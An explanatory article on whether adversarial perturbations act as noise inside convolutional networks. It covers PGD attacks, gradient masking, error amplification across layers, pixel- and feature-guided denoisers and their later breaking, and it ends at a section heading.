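# Whether adversarial perturbations act as noise in the feature maps of convolutional networks, and what feature denoising is meant to remove

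## What are feature maps and adversarial perturbations, and what could "noise" mean here?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image in a series of layers, each of which detects local patterns in the output of the layer before it. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020 (Li, Adeli and colleagues, *Image Classification with CNNs*, Stanford lecture slides, 2025), but transformers, a different design, have largely replaced them since. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes a convolutional network assign the image to the wrong class.

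In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research suggested that adversarial perturbations create noise inside the network, and that filters built into the network could suppress it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "noise" means.

### Convolutional layers and feature maps

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers with three channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter or kernel, across this grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Li and colleagues use the example of a 32×32 image and a 5×5 filter. The filter spans all three channels, so each position yields a sum of 75 products, plus a constant. The filter fits in 28×28 positions,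 so the results form a 28×28 grid. This grid is a feature map, and its numbers are activations. A layer with six filters produces six feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer.

A feature map's content depends on the filter's weights. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its section *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, gives a simple example of a 1×1 filter with weight +1 on the red channel and −1 on the green. Its feature map is positive in red regions, negative in green ones and zero in grey ones. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position and ignores neighbouring positions, which matters for feature denoising because Xie and colleagues put one in each of their denoising blocks. In trained networks, first-layer filters often respond to edges or opposing colours, and deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or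 letters, so people who inspect a deep feature map expect to find activity where the object is.

Between convolutions, the network applies a nonlinear function to every activation, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. With ReLU, a small change in the input can turn an activation from zero to a positive number.

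Most of the experiments on feature denoising use residual networks, or ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had found that very deep plain networks trained worse than shallower ones, so they built the network from blocks that compute F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F is a short stack of two or three convolutional layers. The "+ x" is a skip connection, which adds the input to the output of F channel by channel, so F has to learn only a correction. The skip connection also carries forward any perturbation in the input.

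The blocks form four stages. He and colleagues labelled them conv2_x to conv5_x; Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, wrote res2 to res5, and Xie and colleagues kept that notation. From each stage to the next, the feature maps halve in height and width while the number of channels doubles. For an input of 224×224 pixels the three deeper versions of the network look like this:

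| Stage | Size of each feature map | Channels | Blocks in ResNet-50 | Blocks in ResNet-101 | Blocks in ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 56×56 | 256 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| res3 | 28×28 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| res4 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| res5 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After res5, the network averages each feature map to one number. A final layer turns the 2,048 averages into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs, has 1,000 classes.

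### Adversarial perturbations

If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y, a perturbation δ is adversarial when the classifier assigns x + δ to a different class, δ stays within an agreed size limit, and x + δ is still a valid image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives essentially this definition. The usual limit, and the one used throughout here, is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The largest change to any pixel value is called the L∞ norm of δ, so the limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

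Papers write ε on different scales. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Xie and colleagues write ε = 16 to mean 16 steps on that scale. Other papers first rescale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, then write the same limit as 16/255 or 16/256. Some give decimals, such as 0.031 for 8/255. Dividing by 256 instead of 255 makes a negligible difference. Limits of 4 and 16 are both common in work on ImageNet, however, and the gap between them is large. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may shift all 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image.

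The standard way to compute δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attack needs a loss function L, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on the true class. Starting from a random point within the allowed range, the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, shifts every value by a small fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. The attacker repeats this, typically for ten or more rounds:

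$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and Π for the projection back into the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

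The same paper framed the defence, adversarial training, as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights to keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images against the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. If the true inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it. But PGD only finds a lower bound on that maximum, so a small loss under PGD doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack would fail. Stronger attacks also take more computation, because every PGD step requires another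 pass through the network.

### Kinds of attack and measures of robustness

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defended network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to query the network and observe its outputs, or may compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the defended one. Black-box attacks are generally weaker. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones.

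Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class and succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that class. The difference matters with 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attacker can settle for whichever of the 999 wrong classes is easiest to reach, while a random target may be very different from the object in the picture. Xie and colleagues used random targets in their white-box tests.

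Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Some papers instead report the attacker's success rate. For targeted attacks, the two do not add up to 100%, since the attack may miss its target and still cause an error. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports success rates for random targets and accuracy for untargeted attacks. Xie and colleagues report accuracy even for targeted attacks, counting any wrong answer as a failure of the defence. Robust accuracy is meaningful only alongside the attack, the value of ε and the choice of target. It is always an upper bound, because a better attack might find adversarial images that this one missed.

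That bound can be very loose. Gradient masking makes a network appear robust because its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial images that still exist. Croce and Hein demonstrate this with a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network's logits were so large that the probability of the predicted class rounded to one and nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so PGD made little progress. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, and the same attack produced a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

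Training can also cause gradient masking. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured how far the loss near an image could depart from a linear prediction based on its gradient. The largest departure was on the order of 10 with one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. The networks trained on weak attacks had learned a loss surface so irregular that gradients were a poor guide to it, but this doesn't mean there were no adversarial images nearby. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 were found soon afterwards to depend on gradient masking.

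To make such failures easier to catch, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, is also a white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has become the common benchmark. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed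 Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Four things "noise" could mean

To talk about what an attack does inside the network, write f_l(x) for the activations of layer l on image x. The feature perturbation at that layer is the difference between the activations on the attacked image and those on the clean one:

$$d_l = f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)$$

The feature perturbation is defined as a difference, with no assumption that it is noise or has any other particular structure. At the input it is δ, and ε limits its size. Deeper in the network nothing limits it directly, and its size relative to the clean activations can grow from layer to layer, which is known as error amplification. At the end of res3 in a ResNet-50, it consists of 401,408 numbers. Researchers can compute it because they have the clean image, but a filter inside a deployed network receives only the sum of the clean activations and the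 perturbation. Separating the two requires an assumption about how they differ, and "noise" can refer to at least four such assumptions.

The loosest sense of "noise" is **size**, meaning that the attacked activations lie far from the clean ones. We can measure this by dividing the norm of the feature perturbation by the norm of the clean activations. But a large ratio shows only that the activations have moved. Swapping the photograph for a different one would also give a large ratio, and nobody would call that difference noise.

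Xie and colleagues mostly identify noise by its **location**. Their leading example is a picture of a digital clock that a ResNet-50 classifies as a space heater after a PGD attack with ε = 16. In a res3 feature map of the clean image, the activity is mainly on informative parts of the picture. In the same map of the attacked image, there is also activity across irrelevant regions, which they call feature noise. Identifying this noise requires judging which regions are relevant, and they concede that the effect is easy to see but hard to quantify. Adding a denoising block and retraining tends to change the magnitudes of all the features, so it is hard to compare noise levels between two networks.

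In statistics and signal processing, "noise" usually implies **randomness**, meaning that it varies by chance and independently of the signal. A camera's electronics, for example, add a small random error to each pixel whatever the picture shows. Averaging works well against such errors because independent errors partly cancel; the mean of nine of them, from a 3×3 patch, is typically a third as large as any one. To be noise in this sense, an adversarial perturbation would have to be independent of both the image and the classifier. At the pixel level, an ordinary PGD perturbation is independent of neither, since the attacker computes it from this network's gradients at this image. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an intermediate case, universal attacks, in which a single perturbation fools a network on most images and so depends on the classifier but not on the particular image. Dependence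 at the pixel level does not settle whether the feature perturbation deep in the network looks random enough for averaging to reduce it.

In the last meaning, noise is a pattern that carries no **class information**, so it could not be used to predict any class. An attack that makes a network classify a clock as a space heater has introduced something the network uses as evidence for space heaters. It is harder to tell whether that evidence is an accident of the network's weights or a pattern that does accompany space heaters in photographs. Researchers call the second kind of pattern a non-robust feature, because it predicts the class in real data but a small perturbation can reverse it. If attacks work by manipulating non-robust features, a filter that removes those features also removes information the network was using to classify clean images.

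An attack can be noise in some of these senses and not in others. A feature perturbation might be large and scattered across the background, yet be fully determined by the image and the weights and point consistently towards one class. Random static with the same ε is independent of the image and the weights and carries no class information, but it may barely disturb the deeper layers. A picture of a messy feature map is therefore not enough to decide whether a perturbation is noise, and each meaning needs its own test. The sections below cover these tests, beginning with size.

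## How does a small change in the pixels grow inside the network, and why is cleaning the image not enough?

An adversarial perturbation grows inside the network because each filter adds up many small changes in its input, and each layer then adds up the changes from the layer before it. This growth also explains a 2017 finding that a denoiser could remove most of a perturbation from an image without making the classifier any more accurate.

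### Adding up many small changes

If a linear filter has n weights, each +1 or −1, an attacker who knows them can raise every pixel that has a weight of +1 by ε and lower every pixel that has a weight of −1 by ε. Every change then pushes the output up, and the output rises by nε. Someone who doesn't know the weights might choose at random whether to raise or lower each pixel by ε. About half of those changes push the output up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel and typically leave a shift of about ε√n. The filters in the first layer of a ResNet cover 7×7 pixels in three channels, so n = 147. The matched perturbation shifts the output by 147ε and the random one by about 12ε, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

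The classifier's decision depends on how large this shift is compared with the clean activation. Suppose the pixel values under the filter vary around their average by about 60 steps and are unrelated to the weights. The clean output is then typically about 60 × √147, or 727. With ε = 4, the random perturbation shifts it by about 48, or 7%, the same ratio as in the pixels (4 to 60). The matched perturbation shifts it by 588, or 81%. In this simplified case, the filter leaves the relative size of random noise unchanged and multiplies that of the matched perturbation by √n. The real figures differ because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other and trained filters respond to that structure.

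*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial images arise mainly because many small pixel changes add up in a weighted sum. If each of n pixels changes by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the sum shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. The paper demonstrated this on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s with what amounts to one linear filter over the whole image. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, the error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on attacked ones.

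Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether random noise could replace attacks during training. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel only reduced this to 86.2%, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. They attribute the difference to cancellation, since the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed set of weights is zero.

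A layer with many filters is harder to attack than a single filter. The first layer of a ResNet has 64 filters, and the attacker may need to raise a pixel's value for one filter but lower it for another. The attacker finds a compromise using the gradient of the loss, which combines each pixel's effects through all the filters and later layers.

The argument also treats the network as nearly linear around each image, which is only roughly true. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the space of images, and its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The clean and attacked images lay in different regions, and a path in the attack's direction crossed more borders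 than a path in a random direction. The sum over n weights therefore describes one filter correctly but only approximates the behavior of a deep network.

### From one layer to the next

A convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then applies ReLU. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, σ_max(W). ReLU cannot add to the stretching, because it never increases the distance between two numbers. The feature perturbation at layer l therefore obeys

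$$\|d_l\|_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|d_{l-1}\|_2$$

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. If the largest singular value is below 1, the layer must shrink the perturbation. If it is above 1, the layer may enlarge it. Because of the skip connection, the factor for a residual block is at most one plus the bound for F, its stack of convolutional layers.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues derived this bound in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They applied it to AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The factors ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. They cautioned that such a large bound doesn't prove that any small perturbation has a large effect, although a small bound would guarantee that none does.

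In practice the bound is very loose. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) give two reasons in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each layer stretches its input most in one particular direction, and the previous layer's output may never point that way. ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, also tend to bring activations closer together. For the five convolutional layers of their copy of AlexNet, the product of the layer bounds was 2,510. When they computed how much the five layers together could stretch a tiny perturbation of each of 500 ImageNet photographs, the largest factor was 1.44.

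Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's exact maximum stretch is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. Their product bound for AlexNet was 36 million. Accounting for how closely the directions of successive layers line up lowered the bound to about 5.5 million, which is probably still well above the true value.

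Zou and colleagues also drew a million random pairs of photographs and divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between the images. The largest ratio was 0.0073. The network could therefore stretch a tiny perturbation in the worst direction almost 200 times as much as the difference between two ordinary photographs. A perturbation can dominate the features without growing in absolute terms if the network shrinks everything else much more, so error amplification refers to the perturbation's relative size.

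The worst direction, the one the network stretches most, varies from image to image and describes only very small perturbations. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compared actual adversarial perturbations with this direction at each image. The two lined up less closely as the perturbations grew larger, as one would expect if the network becomes less linear further from the image.

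Random weights would not produce the same effect. In *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, Altinses and Schwung (2026) calculated how much a sensor fault grows on average in a linear layer with independent random weights. In a fully connected layer, the expected squared length of the output is the squared length of the input times a constant, whatever the input's direction. The same constant applies to the clean signal, so on average the relative size of the fault does not change. To grow relative to the signal, a perturbation must match structure that the weights acquire through training.

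### Measuring the growth

The bound sets a limit on the growth, but the growth itself has to be measured. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, did this at Tsinghua University and gave error amplification its name. For a clean image x and any altered version of it x_p, they computed

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

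at each layer l. This is the relative size of the feature perturbation, and both norms are sums of absolute values. An E_l of 0.1 means that the activations have changed by a tenth of their total size, and an E_l of 1 means that the change is as large as the activations themselves.

Liao and colleagues measured E_l in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made attacked images with ε = 16 by repeating the FGSM step four times against three networks together, then averaged E_l over 30 of these images and drew a second curve for images with Gaussian noise. At the top of the network, the perturbation from the attack was much larger than the one from the noise. This agrees with the arithmetic for a single filter, but the test covered only 30 images, one classifier and one attack, and the paper presents the result only as curves. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in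 Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) compute almost the same ratio to decide which layers of a small intrusion detector need the most protection.

A later study asked where in the network the growth happens. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, took the squared length of the feature perturbation at each stage k, divided it by the number of activations there, D_k, and compared each stage with the one before:

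$$A_k = \frac{\|d_{k+1}\|_2^2 / D_{k+1}}{\|d_k\|_2^2 / D_k}$$

Yun and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If A_k is 4, the typical change per activation has doubled. Unlike E_l, A_k is not scaled by the size of the clean activations, so a stage with large activations can have a high A_k for any kind of change. They therefore crop images, flip them and add random noise, and use the resulting mean A_k plus three standard deviations as the reference value for each transition.

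They tested two ResNets and two VGG networks, an older design without skip connections, on three datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered images exceeded the reference value at one or more transitions. The largest A_k made up 70% of the sum of all A_k. In the ImageNet ResNets, the largest A_k was most often at the step into the last stage, called res5 here. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was usually at the step from the final features to the logits, and in the ImageNet VGG networks it was at the first stage.

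The 87.5% is stronger evidence than the 70%, because growth factors multiply from layer to layer and a share of their sum can be misleading. Suppose a network has eight transitions, with a factor of 33 at one and 2 at each of the others. The largest factor makes up 70% of the sum, but the seven small ones together multiply the squared perturbation by 128, which is more than the largest factor does.

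Yun and colleagues describe the pattern as a hypothesis that depends on the setting. Their detector is based on it and flags images whose intermediate activations don't fit the final ones. When the attacker tried to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time, the combined system withstood only 21% to 23% of attacks at ε = 8, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images. So an attack can succeed without leaving an obvious jump.

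*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports growth in a ResNet-18 by another measure, the number of features an image activates. It identifies these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Images attacked with PGD activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images in the early and middle layers, and 2.8 times as many in the last stage. With the single-step FGSM attack, the ratio in the last stage was only 1.02, so growth with depth also depends on the attack method.

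### Why a cleaner image may not help

The obvious defence against a small change to the pixels is to remove it before the image reaches the classifier. Liao and colleagues first tried this by training two denoising networks on attacked images, with the clean originals as the targets, and leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. Both networks learned to minimise the difference in pixel values between their output and the clean image, and they call this type a pixel guided denoiser.

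The first was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it from there. Fine detail gets lost on the way. The second was a U-net, which has extra connections that carry detail around the narrow part. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image, so it doesn't have to redraw the whole picture. The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, attacked without regard to the denoiser. Pixel error here means the distance from the clean image:

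| | Accuracy, clean images | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At ε = 16, the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error but slightly lowered accuracy, while the autoencoder removed less than a fifth of the error and more than doubled accuracy. Even more surprisingly, at ε = 4 the autoencoder's output was twice as far from the clean image as the attacked image was, yet accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%.

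Liao and colleagues use E_l to explain why the U-net fails. Its output began with a much smaller perturbation than the attacked image, but the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was close to the perturbation from the full attack and far above the one from Gaussian noise. They give no such curve for the autoencoder. Its accuracy may be better because it discards fine detail of every kind, including the detail that the attack depends on. This loss of detail would also explain why its accuracy on clean images falls by 18 points (first column).

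The U-net did help against attacks computed on a different network, Inception v4. At ε = 16 it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%, while the autoencoder reached 48.8%. A transferred perturbation matches the classifier's weights less closely, so the part that survives denoising probably does less damage.

Even a denoiser much better than the U-net might leave enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They deleted a randomly chosen part of the true perturbation, which no real defence has access to, and left the photograph itself untouched. The classifier was a ResNet-152 with about 79% accuracy on clean images. Against FGSM with ε = 4 or 8, deleting half of the perturbation barely improved accuracy. Deleting 80% at ε = 8 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

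The single filter from earlier helps show why cleaning the image is not enough. After 80% of a matched perturbation is removed, the rest still shifts the output by about 29ε, more than twice the effect of random noise on all 147 inputs. Removing part of the perturbation reduces its effect proportionally, but the remaining changes all still push the output in the same direction.

Niu and colleagues also split the perturbation into four frequency bands, one with the coarse structure and three with fine detail in different directions. Many input filters are designed on the assumption that attacks are mainly in the fine detail. But against PGD at ε = 8, deleting any one band left accuracy at 2% or less. Accuracy reached 70% only after they deleted the coarse band and two of the three fine ones. A filter that deleted those bands from a whole image would also remove most of the picture.

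### Training the denoiser on the classifier's activations

Liao and colleagues concluded that pixel error was the wrong thing to minimise. They kept the U-net but replaced its loss with the difference that remains deep inside the classifier:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|$$

Here x̂ is the denoised image and x is the clean one. To train the denoiser, they passed both images through the frozen classifier, used the difference between their activations at layer l as the loss, and backpropagated it through the classifier to update the denoiser's weights. This loss penalizes an error in the pixels only to the extent that it changes the activations at layer l. They call the result a high-level representation guided denoiser.

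They tried three versions. One compared activations at the last convolutional layer, another compared the logits, and the third used the ordinary classification loss, which requires correct labels. They compared these with a network from ensemble adversarial training, which trains on attacks computed against several other networks and was then the leading defence on ImageNet.

| | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 4, transferred | ε = 16, transferred |
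|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| U-net, loss on features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-net, loss on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| U-net, loss on class labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

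With the architecture unchanged, the new loss raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 13.8% to about 70%. The denoisers also needed less training, under 30 epochs on attacked versions of 30,000 photographs, while ensemble adversarial training had taken about 200 epochs on 1.2 million. The logit-trained denoiser also worked in front of a ResNet it had not trained with, raising accuracy at ε = 16 from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% from a denoiser trained on that ResNet. It also protected 250 classes that Liao and colleagues had left out of its training. A version with the loss on features won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference against 106 other teams.

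The E_l curves also changed. At the final layer, the perturbation left by the logit-trained denoiser was close to the one from Gaussian noise, but in the pixels it was larger than the perturbation the attacker had added.

Liao and colleagues plotted the change each denoiser subtracted against the true perturbation, pixel by pixel. The pixel-trained denoiser subtracted too little on average, while the logit-trained one subtracted too much, with wide scatter. They infer that the logit-trained denoiser removes some of the attack and also adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. Adding a perturbation isn't denoising in the ordinary sense. It works because the loss depends only on how well the logits are restored, and a well-chosen counter-perturbation restores them as well as a clean image would.

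### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

All of these scores depend on the attacker not knowing that the denoiser exists. Liao and colleagues computed their attacks on the classifiers alone, then passed the images through the denoiser. They describe the main tests as white-box, but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, dropped that assumption. Using the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released, they treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and attacked it with ordinary PGD. The denoiser is a neural network with no random element, so PGD can compute gradients through it without any special technique. Accuracy at ε = 4 was 0%, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported 74% to 76%. When Athalye and Carlini chose a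 wrong class in advance, the attack made the network predict that class every time.

Athalye and Carlini argue that security against attackers who are unaware of the defence has no practical value, since any serious attacker would consider that one might be in place. Even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker may know the type of defence and lacks only its exact parameters. Their note also covers Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The replacement step has no usable gradient, so they substituted an approximation, and accuracy again fell to 0%.

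These attacks are consistent with the E_l measurements, because the denoiser did suppress the growth of the perturbations it had trained on. But a denoiser followed by a classifier is a longer network, and an attacker can fit a new perturbation to that network's weights just as before. Liao and colleagues had trained against a fixed set of 210,000 attacked images, none of them computed with the denoiser in place. The following year, Xie and colleagues moved the denoising filters inside the network and generated new attacks against the whole network during training.

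### Filtering an image after adding random noise

Some recent work on input filters adds noise on purpose. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the most weight to those that are both close by and similar in colour. This smooths flat areas and keeps edges sharp. They applied the filter ten times to each image during both training and testing, so the classifier could adapt to filtered images.

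On CIFAR-10, the filter raised accuracy only from 0.2% to 1.0% against PGD-type attacks at about ε = 8. When Stalder and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to the test images instead of an attack, the same filter raised accuracy from 31.9% to 60.3%. If the adversarial perturbation behaved like random noise in the pixels, the two results should have been much closer.

Adding noise before filtering had a far larger effect. The noise had a standard deviation of about 46 steps, roughly six times the attack's limit. Accuracy on attacked images was 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with noise followed by the filter, a gain larger than the sum of the two separate gains. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 67.9%. Stalder and colleagues suggest that noise and filtering stop different attacks. In their account, noise moves the image out of an adversarial region if that region is thin, while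 a filter pulls the image back towards its clean version and fails if the region extends close to that version.

Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. The network adds different noise each time the attacker computes a gradient, so the gradient is partly wrong. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over several random draws. With averaging, the 36.5% fell to 18.9%. The true figure may be lower still, because the attack averaged only two draws per step. The attack also ran for 50 steps instead of the first attack's 10, so the extra steps may account for some of the drop.

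The filter does not always fail on its own. On ten ImageNet classes, with larger images and ε of about 4, it raised accuracy from 10.9% to 27.0%. Averaging made no difference because the filter has no randomness. But noise alone reached 38.2% in the same setting, and adding the filter to it brought no further gain.

Combining the noise and the filter also helped adversarially trained networks. For a small wide residual network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.28% without them and 67.24% with them. When AutoAttack averaged over the noise, accuracy with them fell to 62.36%, which reduced the gain from nine points to four. Stalder and colleagues think the filter also masks gradients to some extent, especially for perturbations larger than those used in training. To get around this, they designed an attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter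 alone, and the defended networks were still more robust than the undefended ones.

Their largest network reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the best earlier network of its kind. Its accuracy fell to 73.00% when the attack used averaging. Averaging wouldn't help an attacker against the earlier network, which adds no noise, so the earlier network remains slightly ahead in that comparison. However, the new network is about half the size and was trained on a tenth as many synthetic images.

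## Is the change in the feature maps noise, or a signal the network uses?

A large feature perturbation could be clutter that hides the activity produced by the object, in which case a filter might remove it. It could also be evidence for a wrong class, which the network uses just as it uses evidence in a clean photograph. The feature maps of attacked images look cluttered, but most experiments that test for class information find some.

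### What the feature maps show

The case for noise starts with feature maps like the res3 map of the digital clock, where the attack added activity across irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues selected that channel at random, and their other examples show the same pattern. They call the extra activations "hallucinated" and propose that these can overwhelm the activations from the real content, causing the network to give a wrong answer.

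This explanation assumes that strong activations mark meaningful content, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge is a hypothesis, though a common one. If it holds, a strong activation on a blank wall is a mistake, and enough such mistakes would account for the wrong label. But an activation's effect on the logits also depends on the weights in later layers, which may multiply a faint activation by a large number and a strong one by almost zero. A few maps from a stage with 512 channels can't show which activations changed the answer. Xie and colleagues did not measure the noise, though they believe its appearance "reflects a real phenomenon". They describe it as data-dependent noise that the attacker generates, so they do not claim that it is random.

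In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found that attacked images produce larger activations than clean ones and spread them more uniformly over the channels. Both findings fit noise, which would also add a little activity to every channel. Adversarial training corrected the size of the activations but not their uniformity, so Bai and colleagues built a module that suppresses channels.

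However, the extra activity is greater in some channels than in others. *CIFS* (2021) examined the last activations before the logits in a normally trained ResNet-18. Clean images mostly activated channels that support the correct prediction, while attacked images tended to amplify channels that count against it. Adversarial training reduced this difference, but about 150 of the 512 channels still responded much more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones.

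Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, tracked how activations change from block to block in two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. At each block, they averaged the activations of all training images in a class to get its centre, then measured how closely a test image's activations matched the direction of each centre. Clean images stayed close to the centre of their own class, while images attacked with ε = 8 gradually moved away from it and ended up closer to the centre of a wrong class.

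In the early and middle blocks, the nearest centre was often still the right one. When a detector flagged an image as attacked, three of these blocks voted on its class, which raised the smaller network's accuracy on attacked images from 5% to 44%. The attack targeted only the ordinary network, so the 44% does not measure robustness. The result suggests that a middle layer can keep evidence of the true class even when its feature maps look cluttered, and that the perturbation in later layers has a direction.

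### Training a new network on attacked images

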